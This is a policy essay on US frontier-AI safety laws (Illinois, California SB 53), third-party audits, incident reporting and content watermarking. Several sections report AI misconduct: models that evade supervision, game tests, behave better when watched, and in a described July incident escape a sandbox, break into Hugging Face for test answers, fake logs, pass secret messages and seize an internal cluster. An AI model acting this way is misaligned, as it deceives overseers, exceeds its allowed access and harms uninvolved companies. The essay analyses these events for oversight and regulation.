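California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, so a developer can use much the same document in all three states. Under the Illinois act, the developer must describe its approach to ten listed subjects. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The act does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe specific tests.

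Testing for dangerous abilities is near the top of the list. The developer defines thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, then explains how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches one. For example, it might set a threshold at the ability to guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen. If a new model reached that threshold, the developer might add filters and restrict who could use it. This kind of harm existed before AI, but the need for these tests is unique to AI because they look for abilities that nobody planned.

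The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade supervision. Suppose a developer has a model write code for its next model, and a second program reviews the code for unsafe changes. The first model might learn to disguise the changes that the reviewer rejects. People also evade supervision. In 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after a trader hid his losses in a secret account. Some bank safeguards, such as having a second person approve large transactions, should also work for AI. But a trader has motives that his employer can investigate, and he can go to prison, whereas a model may learn to evade supervision in training without anyone intending it. The rule addresses a problem unique to AI by making developers look for this tendency in their own products.

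Protecting model weights is a much more familiar problem and is not unique to AI. Weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model. A thief could run it without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer could not get it back. Such a theft could do more damage than most, but companies would protect weights the same way they have protected source code, chip designs and customer records for decades, by limiting access, encrypting files, keeping logs and vetting staff.

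Tampering with weights is harder to deal with than theft. Engineers can detect a change to any file by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the contents. If the file is source code, they can read the altered lines, but altered weights are different numbers whose effect may appear only in rare situations. The act requires developers to address both theft and tampering, but only for "unreleased" weights, which excludes models that anyone can download.

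Internal governance is the least specific to AI of the major subjects. The developer must explain how it makes sure people carry out the framework, and the auditor must assess whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Banks and airlines have to answer similar questions, and an AI company's management could fail as the Post Office's did over Horizon. Several other subjects, such as following industry standards, responding to incidents and keeping the framework up to date, would also fit a safety plan for a chemical plant.

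### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois both protect employees who report dangers, though Illinois does so in a part of the act separate from the framework. The Governor of California (2025) said in a summary of SB 53 that it protects people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models. In Illinois, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Covered employees are those whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the employee has accused.

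Retaliation against whistleblowers is a general problem, since a nurse or an aircraft inspector can also lose a job for reporting a safety problem. A rule for AI may still be worth having because whistleblower laws in many states protect only people who report illegal acts, and training a dangerous model may be legal. AI developers also keep a lot of their work secret, so their safety staff may be the only people who know about a problem.

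The Illinois act is weaker on enforcement. It does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, and it gives nobody a new right to sue. An employee fired for speaking up would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in force. The act also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests if they were made under Section 30, which seems to be a drafting error, since the whistleblower rules are in Section 20 and Section 30 is about something else.

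### What the auditor checks and what the public sees

A developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Illinois also requires the developer to have a framework from that date. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, and their public statements about risk. The audit does not have to cover the whistleblower rules or the duty to report incidents to the state, because they are in other sections.

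The independence requirement is fairly narrow. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the audit's method. The lead auditor must sign the report.

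Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and the act gives them no clear right to demand the full report.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements and breaking the developer's own framework. The audit is stronger than New York City's because an Illinois auditor who finds that a developer ignored its framework has found a violation of the law, while a New York City employer can comply by publishing a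 bad result.

The same penalty gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises weekly tests and runs them monthly has broken the law, while one that promises tests "where appropriate" probably hasn't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the act, criticizes several existing frameworks for commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the developer "may" seek outside advice. Akerman, a law firm, compares the act to federal securities law, because Illinois requires disclosure and leaves it to others to judge the product. On that view, a vague framework at least gives customers a warning, but a biological weapon could harm people who are not customers of any AI developer.

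### Auditing a company and evaluating a model

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with predefined standards. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to run a certain hacking test before each release, and to add safeguards if the model solves more than 60% of the problems. An auditor can find out when the developer ran the test, what the model scored, who approved the release and whether the safeguards were switched on, all without knowing how the model works. The paper points out that outsiders can audit a system that nobody can fully explain, provided the developer keeps good records.

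Accountants and information-security auditors do this kind of checking, known as assurance, every day. One important difference from a financial audit is that an AI developer chooses both the hacking test and the 60% figure, while companies do not write the accounting standards that their auditors apply.

To judge whether the model is safe, evaluators have to ask whether 60% is the right figure, whether the test measures what a criminal would need, and what the model might do in situations the test leaves out. With software written by people, an investigator can sometimes answer such questions by finding the rule responsible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes American Airlines' booking program, which other airlines also used in the 1980s and which listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive.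 People had written that preference into the program, and regulators later introduced rules against it. Evaluators can't look up a language model's preferences in its code, so they have to test the model, and a test only samples its behaviour.

A model can pass a thousand tests without a failure and still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing n harmless conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which is 0.3% for a thousand tests.

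Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that some of their models state that they are probably being tested, and that models tend to behave better when they suspect it. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve that problem.

Cheating on tests is older than AI. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that some of its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge those responsible. An AI model, however, may come to behave differently during tests without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it.

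The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the Illinois audit as a modest one that checks compliance, not a model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. This is mostly right, but Section 10 of the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To verify a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, an auditor has to evaluate the model. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so many auditors will probably ask only whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its claim.

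### A profession that does not exist yet

The trade association NetChoice (2026) told Illinois lawmakers in May that the audit was impossible. It argued that there were no recognised standards, established methods or certified auditors for auditing the safety of frontier models, yet a company could face a $3 million penalty for failing to hire an auditor. NetChoice asked the legislature to remove the audit, or at least to find out first whether anyone could do it. Some of the testimony concerns phrases absent from the final act, such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the point about auditors still applies. Lawmakers responded to concerns of this kind with amendments that, according to the Daily Herald, clarified the auditors' qualifications and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

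Supporters of the law also admit a lack of qualified auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, whose company sells AI assurance, write in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that the act describes "a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written controls but haven't yet built knowledge of frontier models into that work. Specialist laboratories understand the models, but they run tests and don't certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The act forbids a financial interest, a term it leaves undefined, rather than research relationships, which the Malackowskis believe it forbids.

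They do not regard the gap as a flaw, because other professions developed after the public demanded checks. Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, when electrical fires were destroying buildings. They also credit the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around company audits. These precedents are less encouraging than they look, because Underwriters Laboratories could test a wire by heating it until it caught fire, and American states had already been licensing accountants for decades by 1933.

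The reply from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is more persuasive. Auditors have until 2028 to prepare, the law will create demand for them, and their work will mainly be checking compliance. Accountants already have general standards for checking non-financial claims, such as those about a company's carbon emissions or information security. New York City's hiring law, despite its faults, did create a market for auditors. NetChoice is right that no settled standard exists for judging whether a model is safe, but the Illinois law largely avoids requiring that judgment. The audits do require people who understand both auditing and frontier models, but only a small number of developers will have to hire them.

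### Standards, access and money

Unlike Illinois, California has started with rules for auditors. Its legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York removed one from its own law on frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct an audit, and to what standard. In September 2026, California enacted two laws to set those rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic also backed both laws, according to MLex (2026).

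One California law requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", including their technical expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. Another California law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may offer an audit of compliance with California law without registering. Registered auditors may not retaliate against employees for whistleblowing. The first Illinois audits are due before the California register has to open. Virginia has so far only ordered a study, under the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026).

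A draft federal bill would go further than any of these. According to the California committee, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June 2026 that a federal centre should license auditors and that large developers should have to hire one twice a year. The auditors would assess both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. NetChoice's objection would be much stronger against that bill, because an auditor can't call a framework adequate without some view of how safe the models are.

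An auditor who had to form such a view would also need better access than Illinois provides. The act entitles the auditor to materials but does not mention running the model. Under a proposal Anthropic published in June 2026, independent evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and could question its staff. They would then publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any objections to its conclusions or redactions. The evaluators could publish their concerns freely, except for business secrets protected by confidentiality rules, whereas in Illinois the developer redacts the auditor's report.

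Thorough testing also costs money, and developers are the obvious people to pay for it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's models into the AI company Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that OpenAI provided the credits free. An evaluator that depends on such gifts may hesitate to offend the donor, though this doesn't show that the gift influenced METR. The Illinois act doesn't make clear whether free credits would count as a financial interest.

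Anthropic's proposal includes public or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* relies more on auditors' reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Enron had paid Andersen for years, and the firm's reputation collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money. An Illinois developer will likewise choose and pay its own auditor, and may choose a different one the following year.

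## California's incident reports and the OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face

A state can learn of a problem sooner from an incident report than from a yearly audit. California does not require audits, but its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Cal OES said the event fell below the law's threshold.

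### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the Illinois act. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, but every developer above the threshold has to report incidents. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. The last column of the table shows the result of the replacement test for each.

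| Incident, shortened | Must someone die or be hurt? | Are evaluations excluded? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Yes | No | General for theft, enlarged for tampering |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | Enlarged |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes | No | Enlarged |
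| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only those designed to elicit the deception | Unique |

People stole valuable files long before neural networks existed, but the reporting rule for the first kind of incident has odd timing. A July 2025 draft would have made developers report a theft of weights that could lead to safety risks. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), an amendment that September limited the duty to thefts that result in injury or death. By the time anyone is hurt, the thief may have had the model for a year and trained its safeguards away. US explosives law is stricter, since it gives a licensed dealer 24 hours to report missing dynamite, even if none of it has exploded.

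Loss of control, in the broad sense SB 53 allows, is an old problem that AI enlarges. It also has a precedent in software written by people. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread far faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines. Engineers took the program apart within days and found the instructions that made it spread, which they could not have done with a learned system. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and the duty to report it doesn't depend on the cause, so a developer would have to report an injury whether the model was badly configured or had learned to evade supervision.

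Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident on the list that is unique to AI. Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software cheated, and Barings could have looked into its trader's motives. Software written by programmers has no equivalent of a product that learns to mislead its own manufacturer without anyone intending it, and such a product may exist in many copies. Deception is also the only kind of incident on the list that a developer has to report before anyone has suffered harm. That is sensible, because a model that has deceived its developer once gives a reason to distrust its other test results.

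A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Developers file reports in confidence through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, where members of the public can also submit them. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary every year.

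### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers, and its staff had told them to hack, but only within the test. The tests ran in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models escaped this environment. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its servers to get them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

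Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and had announced it on July 16. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

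OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own tests. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside contractor had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and the models had been told they had no internet access. Meta also disclosed a case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models independently compromising uninvolved companies.

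### Which words of the statute decided it

At a hearing on August 10, Snow said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, but did not say which part of the definition he meant (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He acknowledged that everything the state knew came from voluntary disclosure, and said that his office was reviewing the thresholds. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every breach or hack they are involved in.

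Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out, because nobody has reported an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The intrusion therefore doesn't meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe, although it fits one of the listed ways a model could cause one, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A loss of control has to be reported only if it is "causing death or bodily injury", so OpenAI would probably have had to report one if the models had put a single Hugging Face employee in hospital.

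Deception is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites attacks on the systems around the model, but it had isolated the models because it did not want such attacks.

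Two other conditions have to be met. First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. Escaping from a test is not in itself deceptive, but Mission Local reports that METR, the evaluator mentioned in the previous section, found that OpenAI's models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is an obvious way to deceive whoever monitors it. Second, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and says that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. That is evidence of greater risk, though perhaps not of a risk to 50 lives.

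METR's findings and OpenAI's full account came out on August 26, sixteen days after Snow spoke. The argument that OpenAI should have reported the event as deception was therefore much stronger by September than at the hearing. Cal OES may still have been right, but it has not given a reason that addresses this argument.

The legislators overseeing the law also seem to have overlooked this part of it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that a loss of control would count only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but in fact one injury is enough. The background paper describes the reporting duty only in terms of death, injury and financial damage, and leaves out deception.

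### What computer-crime and breach laws covered

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably have violated the act. The act is harder to apply to OpenAI because it requires intent. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction under the act because he had intended to access the computers, even though he had not intended to cause damage. Prosecutors cannot charge the models themselves, and nothing made public suggests that OpenAI's staff, who intended the models to attack practice targets, wanted them to access Hugging Face's servers.

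The authorities can still act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and Hugging Face could try to recover its losses under the liability rules covered in a later section. But someone has to know what happened before an investigation or a lawsuit can begin.

Breach laws exist to make such events known. California requires a business to notify residents when an intruder, whether a person or a model, has acquired certain kinds of unencrypted personal information. A 2022 federal law directs CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to write similar rules for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Companies in those sectors will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. An incident can count as substantial if it disrupts a service or exposes data, even if it injures nobody, so the threshold is much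 lower than California's threshold for AI incidents.

Both laws put the duty to notify on the victim. Hugging Face would have had to notify people if the models had taken their personal information, but OpenAI, as the source of the attack, would not have. This makes sense for ordinary hacking, because the intruder is usually a criminal who won't report the crime. When a model breaks in during a test, however, its owner is an identifiable company that has detailed logs and did not intend the attack, so a state can require it to report. KQED notes that no law now requires public disclosure in these cases, so nobody can say how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

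A rule for AI developers would fill a gap here, but so could a law requiring any business that discovers it has broken into someone else's computers to tell the owner, whether a person or an AI did it. A security firm's human testers can also stray into the wrong company's network. The case for starting with AI is that a single evaluation can involve thousands of copies of a model working for days with no one watching.

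### Near misses in aviation, New York and Europe

American aviation rules also cover incidents in which no one is hurt. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain serious ones, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. For smaller errors, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly. NASA receives about 100,000 of these reports a year.

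*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft or escape of a model. A spokesperson for its sponsor told San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

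Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's. From January 2027, it gives large developers 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline is better for a theft in progress. But either deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of a reportable incident, and OpenAI published its first account of the intrusion within two days of its own security alert.

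The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model. The EU's definition is broader than California's, but the act might still not have covered the model chiefly responsible for the July intrusion. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says this model was a research prototype it never meant to release.

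### What a report about a model needs

A breach report describes how an intruder got in, what was taken and how the victim closed the gap. California's form for AI incidents covers less. It has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Only the last item would be out of place in a report on an ordinary security incident.

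The form should at least ask which model was involved. On July 21 OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers were already using. A week later it said the other model was an internal prototype, and in August it said this prototype had been mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public dataset. A business that relies on GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know both facts. The exact version also matters because a developer can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it without changing its name.

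The model's training is also relevant. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files, had become more common as the run went on, and that training had reinforced it. It also found that models had learned to pass messages through channels they were not supposed to use, which it thinks began with training them to work in teams. Breach reports don't cover a human intruder's upbringing, because it wouldn't help anyone improve security. When the intruder is an AI model, the developer has to look for the cause in its training, and other models with similar training may have picked up the same habits.

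Most importantly, a report should state whether the behaviour comes back. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team noticed a problem on the company's own network. The team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected system, but by July 8 the models had found another way out. The repair had closed the old route without changing the models' tendency to look for routes. Some OpenAI staff had seen models getting forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the people who handled the July problem did not know how significant that was. A duty to write up near misses might have brought the two groups together sooner.

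The circumstances of an incident can help predict a recurrence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. The models rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. A developer that read this in another company's report would know to check what its own models do when they can't solve a task.

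Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 tests come to about one in 47,000, but most of those tests presumably gave the model no internet access, which it would need to break into an outside company. If only 300 tests had given it access, the rate among those would be 1%. A useful report would give both the number of tests in which the behaviour was possible and the number in which it occurred.

### Why flaw databases fit models poorly

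Security researchers already have a way to share what they learn about faulty software. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each publicly disclosed flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. An entry names the product and usually the affected versions. Administrators look up the CVE number to find out whether they need to install a patch, and a separate scoring system rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

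The July events revealed some flaws that suit this system. The models exploited previously unknown weaknesses in another vendor's software, and OpenAI reported them to the vendor, which could fix them for all its customers. The models' readiness to break into a company for the answers to a test fits the system much less well. It is not located in any one component, and it appeared in only some attempts, depending on the task, the safeguards and how long the model kept working. Anyone who fine-tunes a copy of a model may weaken or strengthen this tendency, so a list of affected versions would soon be out of date. An entry also could not point to a patch, since retraining only makes the behaviour less likely.

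Researchers could still keep a shared record of model flaws, but it would look more like a drug's list of side effects than a list of broken parts. A doctor who reports a side effect gives the dose, the patient's condition and whatever else the patient was taking, and regulators look for patterns across many reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which SB 53 builds on, recommended adverse event reporting, a term from medicine.

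### OpenAI's request and Wiener's criticism

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the request in September. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposes that developers give prompt written notice when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. It also lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI has supported. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) warned the state against burdensome rules and asked how the Space Race would have gone if California had regulated its aerospace industry that way.

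Companies often find regulation more attractive once they can afford to comply with it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The proposal is still a good one. It would require notice even if nobody was injured, and it would cover both the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three cases. But the notice would go to the victim, and Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked. OpenAI also told it who was responsible a day or so after finding out. The proposal would also miss incidents that stayed inside the developer's network. In mid-July, the same models gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and there was no outside victim to notify. For anyone worried about developers losing control of AI, that incident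 is at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, though the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener is probably right, since SB 1047 would have made developers report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

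SB 53's annual review does not address this problem, however. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. The review could help with a smaller gap. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold, and one of the models in Anthropic's cases was below it.

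Cal OES has briefed developers on their duties and is writing procedures for handling reports. The Assembly held a review of the law on October 27 (California State Assembly, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*). The state also plans mandatory standards for developers, which the section on pre-release review covers. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as one of the things California still needs to do.

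### The case for a high threshold

Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures would probably give the state more information than a report under SB 53. She had a point, because OpenAI published a long technical account, while a statutory report can be a paragraph that the public never sees. A lower reporting threshold might add only paperwork if companies volunteer this much, but OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already announced the attack, when silence would have been risky. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside inquiry. Mission Local reports that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its investigation.

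A better argument for a high threshold is that a low one could overwhelm Cal OES with trivial reports. Models often cheat on tests, mostly in harmless ways such as looking up an answer. OpenAI's advisers had to sort through billions of actions to understand one incident, and a state office has far fewer people who could do that. Ziosi and colleagues list how incident information is sorted as one of the design choices that will shape how the law works for years.

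Developers might also test less if every alarming result led to a report, and perhaps an inquiry by the attorney general, since they could avoid both by not running the tests that produce such results. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the lesson of July was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". The risk of discouraging tests is a strong reason to exempt what a model does inside an evaluation from reporting, including evaluations meant to bring out deception.

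It is a much weaker reason to exempt a model that leaves the evaluation. Such events appear rare enough for a small office to read the reports, and a developer that wants to avoid filing them can improve its containment and still run the test. California could require a report whenever a model escapes the environment its developer confined it to or enters a system without permission, even if no one is hurt. Lesser failures could be reported to a confidential channel like NASA's, run by someone other than the attorney general.

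## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated content are for the people who see it. The main worry behind them is forgery, which people can commit without AI. Four days before Britain's 1924 general election, the Daily Mail printed a letter, almost certainly forged, in which the Soviet official Grigory Zinoviev urged British communists to prepare for revolution. A generative model could now write that letter in seconds, or make a video of Zinoviev reading it. The European Union, California and China all require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but they differ on whether text needs a mark and whether the public should be able to see the marks.

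### The rules in the EU, California and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide generative systems and organisations that use them. Providers must mark text, images, audio and video in a way that a machine can detect. Users must visibly label deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The act doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who fakes a video of a teacher doesn't have to label it.

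Both duties began on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the act, gave providers four more months to start marking the output of systems already on the market. That period ended on December 2, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), so Article 50's marking duty now covers both old and new systems. A large company that ignores it risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

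The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. It is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories put signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words), which includes many scam messages, gets neither. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), one of the code's drafters defended this threshold by saying that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts.

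California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, and the state rewrote much of it eight weeks later. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amending law, SB 1000, removed an exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users and dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. Providers must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, that gives the company, the system, the date and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible, though the legislature acknowledged in SB 1000's findings that "AI provenance technology is still developing" (quoted in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*).

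China's labelling measures have applied since September 1, 2025. Providers must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a version without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Social media platforms have to check uploaded files for hidden labels and, depending on the evidence, tell viewers that a post is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated.

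| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Files of all these kinds |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | No duty on AI companies | Content that could mislead the public |
| Online platforms | The code encourages them to keep metadata | Must show provenance data from January 2027 | Must check for marks and label posts |
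| Cameras | No duty | Must offer provenance data from January 2028 | No duty |
| Position in December 2026 | In force; extra time for older systems ended on December 2 | In force since August 2; amended on September 30 | In force since September 1, 2025 |

The strictest rule can determine what companies do in places it doesn't cover. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Californians therefore receive watermarked text, although California law doesn't require the watermark.

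### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera creates a record of the device, the time and the settings. It adds a hash of the image, a short code like the checksums that reveal tampering with model weights, and signs the record with a private key stored in the camera. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to check whether the image has changed.

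If the photographer later crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one. A newspaper can then trace the file from the camera to the finished version. An AI company uses the same method, but its record states that a model made or processed the file. The standard works equally well for a photograph, a scanned painting and a generated image, so this remedy isn't specific to AI.

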